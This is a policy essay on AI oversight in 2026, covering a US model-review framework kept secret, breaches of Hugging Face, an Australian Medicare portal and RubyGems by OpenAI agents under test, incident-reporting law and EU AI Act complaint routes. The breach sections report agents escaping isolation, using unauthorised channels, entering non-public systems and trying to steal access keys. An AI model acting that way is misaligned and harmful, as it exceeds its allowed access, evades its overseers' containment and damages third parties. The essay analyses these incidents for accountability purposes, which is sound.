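The Treasury, CISA and the Department of War run the clearinghouse in voluntary collaboration with companies. The White House said it had built the clearinghouse with open-source software partners and American infrastructure companies, according to the National Law Review, but did not name the participating companies. The Treasury's public remarks suggested that the clearinghouse would focus on financial institutions at first. At launch there was no guidance on how a company could join, how the clearinghouse would set priorities or what would happen to confidential information.

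Gold Eagle is a clearinghouse for reports of software flaws found with AI. It tries to check the findings, decide which are most urgent and remove duplicates, which are likely when several companies scan the same widely used program. It sends selected reports to VINCE, an online system for coordinated disclosure run by the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University. The person reporting a flaw, the coordinators and the software's maker can work on it together there. The maker writes a fix, and operators install it.

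The Carnegie Mellon centre has coordinated disclosures since 1988, and VINCE has existed since 2020, so this half of the process has a track record. The newer half also depends on Congress extending the protections in a 2015 law, which shields companies from some liability when they share information about cyber threats. Those protections were due to expire on 30 September 2026. In August the Senate passed an extension into December, but the House version of the bill left it out. A senior official said at the launch that the effort would be "fundamentally challenged" without the protections, according to Protect Democracy.

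An operator can contribute a good deal here. A power company might report a flaw in its own equipment, or explain that a fix would require shutting down a substation and would be better done in spring. Even the small water utility could benefit if the clearinghouse persuaded the maker of its controllers to issue a fix.

None of this gives operators a part in release decisions. Gold Eagle comes under section 2 of the order and the review of new models under section 3, and the National Law Review notes that the clearinghouse does not alter the review. This separation is a little odd, because a list of serious unrepaired flaws would be useful to anyone deciding whether to release a model that is better at hacking. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA have roles under both sections, so officials may well consider those flaws during the review anyway. However, the order does not require them to pass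 operators' evidence to the developer, or require the developer to wait until the worst flaws are fixed.

### The unpublished framework

The framework for reviewing models was due on 1 August. On 3 August an official confirmed that the administration had finished it and would discuss it with industry partners the next day, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026). Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House would not say what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. One official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone", a remark Protect Democracy quoted in its complaint.

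Semafor reported that a select group of technology companies got a preview of the review framework. Developers of open-source models were largely left out, according to Stan's *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026). The framework is separate from the White House Accord, whose signatories have agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

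On 9 September more than two dozen organisations asked Trump to publish the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology led the letter, whose signatories ranged from Americans for Prosperity on the right to Public Citizen on the left. They argued that a government able to restrict the public's access to powerful models has a duty to disclose the standards and procedures it uses. They also said that showing the framework only to the largest AI companies could disadvantage smaller developers and encourage regulatory capture, and that Congress needed to see it while considering legislation.

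The letter's signatories mainly asked the government to publish the rules, though they accepted that it might have good reasons to withhold some parts. Publication would give affected organisations notice of the rules but no role in applying them. The signatories also asked the government to develop the framework transparently, but they did not propose a hearing or a reserved seat. None of them was a bank, a hospital or a utility.

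Protect Democracy had already requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets people ask for government records, and sued on 1 September. Rothrock (2026), in *Declaration of Arthur E. Rothrock in Support of Plaintiff's Motion*, gave evidence supporting the suit as head of a downstream provider that builds AI software for lawyers. The government's first response ran to 132 pages. Marcus (2026), who had seen the pages, wrote in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that the framework had been revealed "very partly".

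On 30 October the Office of the National Cyber Director refused to release any of the 30 records it had found, despite an agreement with the group in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). The records included a seven-page document entitled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). The exemptions the government claimed for this document included one for classified information. That is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August, unless the document contains details of the secret test.

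### Secrecy and speed against open procedure

There are good reasons to keep the test secret. A developer that knew the questions could train its model to score just below the threshold, and attackers would learn which abilities worried the NSA most. Protect Democracy did not ask for the classified benchmarks or thresholds. Developers can also reasonably expect confidentiality when they hand over an unreleased model, since a leak could give away years of work.

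Speed matters most when a model is already in use. If someone finds a reliable way round the safeguards on a model with strong hacking abilities, each day it stays available gives criminals more time to use it. A public hearing before a suspension would also alert people who had not yet heard of the method. Some in the industry think the order strikes a sensible balance. Victoria Espinel, head of the Business Software Alliance trade group, welcomed its "voluntary and phased approach" in a statement quoted in TechTarget's *Trump AI order targets frontier model prerelease review* (2026).

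These arguments are much weaker reasons for hiding the rules for choosing trusted partners. A company that does not know the criteria cannot tell whether officials excluded it for poor security or for political reasons. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that the government's role could allow "weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration, as Tom's Hardware reports. Anthropic was in such a conflict. The Defense Department had labelled it a supply-chain risk before the Fable 5 order, so some people suspected that the government was singling it out. The public evidence does not establish that, but secrecy makes the suspicion hard to disprove.

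The government could publish the framework with the sensitive lines removed, along with the criteria for partners and a way to appeal. Operators could then apply for early access, or at least plan for the delay a review might cause. In an emergency, officials could suspend a model before hearing from its customers. The order would expire after a fixed period unless officials gave reasons to extend it. Eighteen days passed between the Fable 5 directive and its withdrawal, which was long enough for a short hearing.

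## The Hugging Face and Medicare breaches: organisations harmed without being customers

The federal review starts only when a developer plans to give a model to outsiders. In June and July 2026, OpenAI was still training and testing its agents (AI models that carry out tasks on their own, using tools such as a web browser) when the agents broke into the systems of two organisations. These were Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and datasets, and Services Australia, the government agency that runs Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. The harm to both organisations did not depend on their having a contract with OpenAI.

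### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. It had tried to isolate them from the internet, but they got round those controls and broke into Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident mainly to a research model that the company used only internally.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. On 16 July it published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), which described an attack by autonomous AI agents, but the company could not tell whose they were. The agents had reached some internal datasets and several credentials (passwords and keys that give access to other systems). Hugging Face was still checking whether they had reached customers' data, and it promised to contact anyone affected. It had to investigate and warn others without the records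 OpenAI held.

OpenAI learned of its role almost by accident. It asked Hugging Face to cancel some of OpenAI's credentials and found that Hugging Face had already done so, according to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026). OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) states that by 20 July the company had concluded that its agents were probably responsible. OpenAI said so publicly the next day, after briefing the Trump administration, according to a source cited by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

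MyJoyOnline reported that the agents also used logins they had found online to enter four other services, which OpenAI did not name. Customers of those services could not tell from the announcement whether they were at risk.

### The Medicare portal

A few weeks earlier, OpenAI had asked an experimental model to research how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the Australian state of Victoria. The model had trouble finding the figures, then discovered a way into the non-public part of the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, where it ran commands, read internal files and wrote files of its own. In a statement in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model had reached anyone's medical records.

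Nobody noticed at the time. OpenAI found the breach two months later, when the Hugging Face incident prompted it to search its older records.

The Medicare dates below are in Australian time and come mostly from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in parliament. The source for the 1 September meeting is Antena 3's *Culmea ironiei*, a Romanian summary of Guardian Australia's reporting.

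| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June | An OpenAI agent enters the Medicare portal (18 June in the United States) |
| 11–13 July | OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face tells the public, without knowing the source |
| 20–21 July | OpenAI concludes that its agents were probably responsible and says so publicly |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the Medicare breach internally |
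| 1 September | OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, meets Australia's deputy prime minister; the breach does not come up |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a Services Australia inbox for security tips from the public |
| 11 September | The agency's staff find the email in a daily check |
| 15 September | They confirm the weakness |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator learn of the breach |
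| Late September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese tells the public |
| 6 October | OpenAI answers questions at a parliamentary hearing |

The email arrived 83 days after the breach. For at least the last 29 of those days, OpenAI knew about the breach and Services Australia did not. The prime minister's office heard nine days after the email arrived. That further delay was largely the government's own, although OpenAI had made it more likely by choosing that inbox. Services Australia's page for tips from the public, *Report a cyber security system risk*, directs people to report cyber-attacks instead to the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber agency. The directorate would not have been hard to find, since it had published a notice about the Hugging Face incident on 24 July (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026).

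OpenAI's email called the matter a "security vulnerability" and offered a briefing. It also said the company had found no evidence of access to credentials, but OpenAI's public statement 18 days later listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved.

### What OpenAI told the hearing

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, flew to Sydney for the hearing and began by apologising. He said the company had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts, but had since learned that it was "better to inform even with partial information", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Kwon agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email.

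When asked why OpenAI had not gone straight to ministers, he said staff had seen a technical problem and looked for technical people to tell. He said the company had been trying to invent a standard for its own voluntary actions (KBC, *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*). He also said OpenAI would support a legal duty to disclose such incidents because it would set clear expectations.

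### RubyGems, which heard from someone else

In May a swarm of agents uploaded more than 2,000 malicious packages to RubyGems, a public library of code for the Ruby programming language. The maintainers stopped accepting new accounts for four days, according to TechRadar's *RubyGems say OpenAI agents responsible for undisclosed swarm attack against its infrastructure*. The agents were using the packages to collect publicly available documents from British local government websites. They also tried to steal users' access keys. RubyGems' team found no evidence that any keys were stolen this way, but the outside researchers who studied the attack could not rule it out.

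Those researchers, from the non-profit Nightingale Collective, traced the swarm to OpenAI and published their evidence on 11 September. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Swarm Hacks RubyGems Package Manager* reports that they understood from people in the RubyGems community that OpenAI had never told the community it was responsible. OpenAI then confirmed that its agents had used the platform. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, saw two possible explanations for OpenAI's failure to disclose the attack, both bad. Either OpenAI could not find the attack in its own logs, or it had found it and decided not to tell anyone.

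### Why nobody could have consulted them

A right to be heard before release would not have helped Services Australia. OpenAI never meant to release the model that entered the Medicare portal, so it had no release decision to make. GPT-5.6 Sol, which took part in the Hugging Face attack, was a model for customers, but a review of its release would mostly have concerned what customers could do with it, whereas the harm came from how OpenAI had set up its tests.

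OpenAI could not have known whom to consult, either. It asked a question about skin medicines, and the agent's search happened to lead to Services Australia. A different question might have led to a university or a pharmacy chain.

Affected organisations could still have had a say in the general rules for testing, because setting those rules does not require predicting which websites an agent will visit. OpenAI has since cut off live internet access in these research environments and gives its models saved copies of web pages instead. People who run public websites might well have asked for this change sooner if anyone had described the training to them.

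Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that, before the breach, OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and leaving their test environments. An embedded evaluator, with access close to an employee's, might have noticed those signs, but representing the websites would not have been the evaluator's job.

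### What incident-reporting law requires

John Bailey complains that nobody has to tell deployers about incidents, and the main laws on frontier models indeed don't require anyone to tell deployers or victims.

| Law | What counts as an incident | Deadline | Who receives the report | Duty to tell victims or deployers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Death or injury from a loss of control or from tampering with or theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model); harm from a catastrophic risk; some cases of a model deceiving its developer | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, a suitable public authority | None |
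| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Much the same as in California, after amendments | 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident has occurred | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services | None |
| Article 55 of the EU AI Act, which has applied since August 2025 | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | "Without undue delay" | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | None |

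SB 53 covers unreleased models, including those in internal testing, but the harm in the Medicare case was not severe enough. Nobody died or was hurt, and the law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage in a single incident. The remaining category requires a model to deceive its developer to get round the developer's controls, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. In OpenAI's account, the Medicare agent got past Services Australia's controls, but nothing there suggests that it deceived OpenAI.

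OpenAI therefore probably had no duty under California law to report the Medicare breach. If it had, the deadline would have been 27 August, two weeks before the email. The report would have gone to a state emergency office, which may pass reports to the governor, the legislature, the federal government and other state agencies. The law does not require that office to tell a foreign government, and it exempts the reports from public-records requests.

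It is harder to judge whether the Hugging Face attack met the test of deception, because the models communicated through unauthorised channels and escaped OpenAI's isolation measures. The developer makes that judgement first.

New York's law was not yet in force. Its 72-hour deadline would have required a report by about 15 August, but its definition of an incident would probably have excluded the Medicare breach for the same reasons as California's.

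Article 55 applies to the most capable general-purpose models, but OpenAI could have argued on two grounds that it didn't cover this breach. First, on the published facts, the breach caused none of the listed harms, since the portal kept working and the agent took no personal records. Second, the Act excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and this model was never going to be released. The EU's voluntary code of practice fits the case better because it sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, but those reports also go to the authorities.

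Ordinary data-breach laws generally put the duty to notify on the organisation that held the data. They are designed for criminal intruders, who would not be expected to notify anyone. In Australia, an auditor had already suggested arrangements to tell Services Australia promptly about breaches elsewhere that exposed Medicare numbers, according to iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure*. A legal duty to notify does not guarantee prompt notice. The same audit found that 71 per cent of the agency's own breach reports to the privacy regulator had taken 50 days or more.

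### What changed afterwards

OpenAI changed its own practice first. Kwon said the company would now notify affected organisations at once and give them regular updates. In the week before the hearing, it had told the New South Wales government about another hack within 48 hours. It was reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). By October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents, and it said the search was costing more than $500,000 a day.

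OpenAI also promised technical help, credits for cyber defence and an Australian task force with independent local experts, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pledges Task Force After Hacking Of Australia Government Website*. These commitments are voluntary, and credits for defensive tools do not pay for the hours that an agency's staff spent on the breach.

On 26 August OpenAI published a 37-page technical report on the Hugging Face incident, and the research organisations METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page analysis. The analysis gave outsiders a second account, but OpenAI had asked the two organisations to look only at events from 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune (2026). The earlier warning signs and the RubyGems attack fell outside that week.

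Anthropic, whose agents had also broken into other organisations' systems, told the Australian hearing that it had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar case there. In the United States, Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester wrote to both companies demanding more information about their security. Anthropic called for stronger shared standards for how developers build and secure test environments (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

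The Australian government held a rapid review and on 10 November accepted all 18 of its recommendations. It did not release the findings, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). The recommendation on reporting is only that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", although several headlines said that Australia would make reporting mandatory. The recommendation creates no duty and sets no start date, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026).

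Albanese went further than the text, promising a regulator with significant penalties and a bill in 2027, according to the Reuters report in The Standard, *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. The police had not opened an investigation into the Medicare breach because nobody had formally reported a crime. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* says the breach broke no current law.

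The proposed obligations include prompt reports to the government, according to UA.News' *Австралія розгляне обов’язкове повідомлення про інциденти з ШІ*, a Ukrainian summary of the Guardian's coverage. In the Medicare case the government was also the victim, so one report would have informed both the regulator and the affected organisation. If the victim were a private hospital, it would depend on the regulator to pass the information on.

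### Should developers have to tell the organisations they harm?

The argument for a duty to notify is mostly practical. Services Australia could not fix a weakness it did not know about, and a criminal could have exploited the same one. Tony Burke, Australia's home affairs minister, said that the time between a weakness being detected and being exploited had fallen from about two and a half years to about ten hours. Even if the ten-hour figure is exaggerated, 29 days is a long time to leave a government agency uninformed.

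The developer is also often the only party with a full record of what its agent did. RubyGems' maintainers did not know for four months who had attacked them or why. A company in that position may have to decide whether to warn its own customers, and it risks alarming them needlessly or staying quiet when it shouldn't.

The case for telling deployers is narrower. No customer was using the experimental Medicare model, so a bank could have done little with a warning about it. Customers of GPT-5.6 Sol had more reason to ask questions after the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI argues in its technical report that the guardrails on its public products would have detected the attack. That would be reassuring if true, but a bank that depends on the model would want to be told this promptly and be able to check it.

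A broad duty to notify could produce many useless notices. OpenAI's review covered billions of agent runs, and some of what it found was trivial. At the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, for example, agents downloaded material that appears to have been public, and their attempts to get past access controls failed. Websites face failed attempts all the time. If every developer reported each one, staff who check an inbox once a day would be even more likely to miss the next serious email.

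Limiting the duty to successful access to non-public systems would remove most of that noise. The duty would then have covered Medicare but not the institute. Some cases would still be hard to classify, such as the Victorian health department, where agents used an exposed access key and it is unclear how much of the information was meant to be open.

Developers also worry that early notices will be wrong. Some will be, but OpenAI spent four weeks on its email to Services Australia and still got the credentials wrong. A short warning followed by corrections would have served the agency better. Such warnings should go privately to the victim first, as in ordinary vulnerability disclosure.

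Liability is harder to deal with, because telling an organisation "our agent broke into your system" is close to an admission, and a company's lawyers will want to soften or delay the notice. Australia is considering a criminal offence of failing to prevent harm by an AI model, which would give them more reason to do so. The government expects to give companies that report promptly some protection from penalties. That seems reasonable, as long as victims can still recover their costs.

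A deadline that runs from discovery is also weak because a developer that doesn't search its logs may never discover a breach. OpenAI went back through its records only after Hugging Face had caught OpenAI's agents. To be much help to other organisations in Services Australia's position, a duty to notify would have to come with a duty to keep those records and search them.

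## The European Union's code of practice and complaint rights

The European Union drew up its detailed rules for frontier developers with about 1,000 participants and published the drafts, whereas the White House has kept its framework for reviewing models secret. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, also gives some affected organisations a right to complain about a developer. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the Act covers any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based, so American developers that do so have to comply.

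Articles 53 to 55 contain the developers' main duties. Every developer of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, give certain information to downstream providers, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Developers of the most powerful models, roughly those trained with more than 10^25 calculations, must also test and secure them, reduce large-scale risks and report serious incidents. Most of the practical detail is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice.

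### Who wrote the code

On 30 July 2024 the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these duties, invited outsiders to help write the code. According to the European Commission, eligible applicants formed a plenary with four working groups. *EU AI Office Kicks Off Development of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Werner, 2024) lists the groups' subjects as transparency and copyright, risk assessment, technical risk mitigation and internal risk management. The AI Office appointed independent experts to chair the groups, and the chairs wrote the text. The other participants commented on it, either at meetings or in writing within two weeks.

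The Commission released the chairs' first draft on 14 November 2024 with a press notice, *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2024). The draft drew on a public consultation that received nearly 430 submissions. The working groups discussed the draft the following week, and the chairs then received 354 written submissions, according to the European Commission's *Second draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published*. Even if each came from a different participant, about two-thirds of the participants sent nothing.

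The second draft appeared on 19 December, with comments due by 15 January. The chairs had so little time between drafts that this one mostly clarified the first and filled in details. A third draft followed in March 2025, with comments due by 30 March. The European Commission's *Third draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* counts around 1,000 participants, including representatives of member states and observers. In the *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the chairs wrote that they needed more time for consultation and deliberation. The final code was due in May but came out on 10 July.

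This was a real opportunity for affected organisations, but using it took a lot of staff time. A large developer could assign a lawyer to each working group, while a hospital association with one policy officer would have had to pick one group and work on the second draft over part of the Christmas holidays.

### Developers' workshops and the complaints about access

The chairs also met developers in separate workshops and considered their views alongside the written comments. The Commission said it would share the minutes with all plenary participants.

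*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that the AI Act itself gives model developers the leading role in drawing up the code and other participants a more limited, supporting one. There is a practical case for this, because developers know how their own tests work and would have to carry out whatever the code required. The code is also voluntary, so it would achieve little if no developer signed it. But this let developers apply pressure by threatening not to sign, which a hospital or a power company could not do.

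*Regulating AI Agents* reports that, as the drafting neared its end, critics complained that several leading American developers had privileged access and too much influence over the final text. The promise to share minutes only partly addresses this complaint, because other participants could see what the developers had asked for only after the meeting, when it was too late to argue against it there.

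It is hard to tell how much the workshops changed the text. The drafts carry the chairs' names, and the Commission's announcements give the number of comments but don't link them to particular changes. Someone asked through AsktheEU, a website for requesting documents from EU institutions, for the names of the organisations and experts who took part in each round.

The code's safety and security chapter added a duty to report serious cybersecurity breaches, which was useful for organisations in Hugging Face's position. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* argues that this duty serves the purpose of the law better than the Act's own list of harms does. LawAI credits a process with many stakeholders and independent experts, but an infrastructure operator cannot tell from that whether its own comments would have made any difference.

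IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice* reports that companies, by contrast, called the EU's digital rules too burdensome, and that both technology companies and businesses that use their products pressed the Commission to delay enforcement of the Act. So not all businesses that use AI wanted stricter rules for the companies that make it. The Commission refused to delay, and the duties for general-purpose models took effect on schedule in August 2025.

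Companies got more of what they wanted in July 2026, when the EU amended the Act through a package known as the Digital Omnibus and postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems. Most of these rules will now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for systems built into regulated products from 2 August 2028, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

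### Who signed

By March 2026, 24 developers had signed the code. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among them. Elon Musk's AI company signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign and has publicly opposed the code.

Meta still has to obey the Act. *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, from artificialintelligenceact.eu, explains that a developer that does not follow the code has to prove its compliance some other way, which may take more time and effort. The Commission has told signatories that they can count on "increased trust" and that it will focus on whether they keep to the code.

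The 2026 amendments slightly reduced the legal weight the code could have. The Commission can no longer approve such codes by a formal legal act, and must instead publish its assessment of whether they are adequate. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) also states that following a code does not create a presumption that a company has complied with the law.

A power company that took part in the drafting could influence what developers should check before releasing any model. After the drafting ended, it needed another way to raise a problem with a particular model.

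### The advisory forum and the scientific panel

Article 67 of the Act creates an advisory forum for industry, small companies, civil society and academia. The Commission appoints the members and must balance commercial and non-commercial interests. The forum advises the Commission and the European Artificial Intelligence Board, which consists of member states' representatives. The forum must meet at least twice a year and can write opinions and recommendations when either body asks for them.

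The forum was formed in June 2026 and has 174 members, according to Tech Jacks Solutions. A hospital association or an energy trade body could apply for a place, but the Act does not reserve any for deployers or infrastructure operators. Because the forum has so many members and need only meet twice a year, it is better suited to general questions, such as how to write guidance for small companies, than to a fault in a model that hospitals are using.

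Article 68 creates a scientific panel, whose members must have relevant expertise and be independent of AI developers. The panel has 60 members, and the AI Office also has a lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate of the University of Oxford, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*.

The panel has a stronger power than the forum under Article 90, which lets it send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or belongs in the most powerful group. The alert must describe the facts and give reasons. The AI Office may then use its investigative powers after telling the Board, but the article does not require it to.

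Affected organisations do not sit on the panel as representatives. An electricity company that discovered a dangerous ability in a model could send its evidence to one of the experts and hope the panel took it up. This route has some advantages over a complaint, because the experts can judge technical evidence and the company would not have to show that the developer broke a rule, but Article 90 gives the company no right to an answer.

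The 2026 amendments leave the articles on the forum, the panel and its alerts unchanged. They amend Article 69 so that a member state asking the experts for help may have to pay them at the rate the Commission pays.

### Two rights to complain

Article 85 contains the general right to complain. Any person or organisation with grounds to think that someone has broken the Act may complain to the relevant market surveillance authority, usually a national regulator. The authority must take complaints into account in its work. The AI Office itself handles complaints about some AI systems, mainly those whose maker also developed the underlying model and those built into very large online platforms or search engines. Consumers, companies and public-interest organisations may use the Office's online form, according to Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank.

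The Act distinguishes between a model and a system, which is a product built around a model for people to use. The European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool* excludes complaints about Articles 53 to 55, the articles that govern models. An organisation can therefore use the tool to complain about a developer's chatbot, but not about the developer's failure to assess the risks of the model inside it.

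*Article 89* allows only downstream providers to complain that a developer has broken the rules for general-purpose models. They must name the developer's point of contact, set out the facts and the provisions concerned, and explain why they think there was a breach. A channel for these complaints opened in summer 2026. According to the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), a company fills in a form, signs it and emails it to the AI Office, with supporting evidence where possible.

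Neither kind of complaint is anonymous, which matters most to small companies. The developer can see the file when it exercises its right to defend itself, and the Commission keeps personal data from the case for ten years after closing it, according to PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems*. A start-up whose only product runs on one developer's model would hesitate to accuse that developer under its own name.

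A third channel lets whistleblowers stay anonymous, even when they answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox. It is mainly for engineers, contractors and compliance staff with inside knowledge of a provider, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026).

The amendments did not change the wording of Article 85 or Article 89. But under the new Article 75a, the AI Office may use its powers after receiving an Article 85 complaint about an AI system, even before it opens a formal investigation.

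### One fault, two complainants

Suppose a widely used model sometimes drops lines from long documents without warning. A software firm has built a product on the model to summarise railway maintenance records, and finds that one summary left out a report of a cracked axle. A hospital uses the developer's own assistant, which runs on the same model, to summarise patients' notes. One summary left out a severe penicillin allergy.

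The software firm is a downstream provider, so it may complain under Article 89. It has to allege a breach of the rules, and a fault is not necessarily a breach. The firm's best argument is probably that the developer has to give downstream providers enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do. The firm has a good case if the developer knew about the missing lines and didn't mention them in its documentation, but it may not have one if nobody knew.

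After the firm sends the form, it gets a reference number. The Commission has promised to examine the information, keep the complaint confidential and tell the firm if the matter falls outside its remit. Article 89 sets no deadline for a decision and does not require the AI Office to investigate. If the firm heard nothing for a year, it could complain to the European Ombudsman about poor administration, but the Ombudsman cannot order the AI Office to investigate.

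The hospital has weaker complaint rights, although its patients are the ones in danger. It did not build an AI system on the model, so it cannot complain under Article 89. It could use the Article 85 tool, since the same company made both the model and the assistant, but it would need to identify a broken rule for AI systems. The rules on accuracy and risk management for high-risk systems do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. The rules already in force mainly ban certain practices and require companies to tell people when they are dealing with AI, and omitting an allergy breaks neither kind of rule.

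If the assistant counts as a medical device, the complaint goes to a national authority instead. The relevant AI Act rules for such devices start even later, in August 2028, but existing medical-device law may give the hospital another way to report the danger.

A national regulator has a stronger position than the hospital. If it has well-founded reasons to suspect that the developer's assistant breaks the Act, it can ask the AI Office to investigate. The AI Office then has four months to say that it will act or explain why it will not. The hospital might therefore do better to persuade its regulator than to fill in the form itself, but the regulator would also need to identify a suspected breach.

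If the hospital's own staff had built the summarising tool on the model, the hospital would probably count as a provider of an AI system and could complain under Article 89, like the software firm. This is odd, because a large hospital with programmers gets a right that a small one lacks, even though both depend on the same model and the small one is less able to find the fault or work around it.

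Neither complainant can delay a release. The Article 89 channel is only for complaints about developers that have already placed their models on the EU market. A complaint about the current model might persuade the developer to fix its successor, but the developer can launch the successor without waiting for the outcome.

It is less clear whether the AI Office could step in before a launch. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models before release. LawAI describes another view, under which a developer planning an EU launch must comply from the start of development, but the Commission cannot enforce the rules until the model is on the market. On that view, a complaint could not stop the launch of a dangerous model, even if the AI Office agreed with it.

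Both organisations would have to pay to document the fault. If the AI Office finds that an AI system breaks the Act, the amendments let it recover the full cost of its supervision from the company responsible, but they do not mention the complainant's costs.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office has had the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and information, and run its own evaluation of a model if these are not enough. It can order a developer to comply or to reduce a serious risk, and ultimately to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

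The amendments left these powers over models unchanged but gave the AI Office new powers over the AI systems it supervises, including inspecting offices and imposing daily penalties. They also require the EU to give the AI Office adequate resources, within the limits of its budget. The office's evaluation unit had only 36 staff when enforcement began, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026).

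The AI Office first used its powers in late August, when it sent developers formal requests for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates the requests to 29 August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August, which is probably right because he represents developers and saw the process first-hand.

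One set of requests dealt with security, independent outside evaluations and how developers monitor their models after release. The Commission has not named the recipients, but Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models.

The other set went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data and had not joined informal talks with the AI Office. According to Mondaq, one purpose was to let copyright holders find out whether a developer had used their work. A photographer has no contract with the developer and no right to complain under Article 89, so here the AI Office could help affected third parties without waiting for them to organise. The AI Office could also easily spot the missing summaries, so it probably did not need a complaint before acting.

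Requests for information are a cautious start. Before enforcement began, researchers and civil-society groups wrote to the Commission, urging it to use its powers "with confidence and resolve". Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the groups, said the first three to six months were likely to shape enforcement for years. A Commission official said the AI Office wanted a "constructive dialogue" with developers and would monitor concerns from national regulators and citizens. The Commission also faces pressure from President Trump, who threatened the EU with "a very big price" after it announced a fine for Google under a different law.

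Stronger enforcement would also create a risk for deployers. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam told Help Net Security that an order to stop using a system until someone could prove its compliance might hurt a business more than a fine. The Act protects the developer's right to respond before the Commission decides, and it requires the AI Office to notify the national authority for the market concerned before restricting or withdrawing an AI system. Neither protection covers the system's customers, so a hospital could lose its AI assistant without a chance to ask for a few weeks to replace it.

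## Asking the public how models should behave

The European Union's drafting process and complaint channels are easiest for organisations with lawyers and policy staff to use. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta have also asked ordinary people for their views, usually a thousand or more at a time. The companies mostly asked how a chatbot should answer, which is a much narrower question than whether a company should train or release one.

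### Collective Constitutional AI

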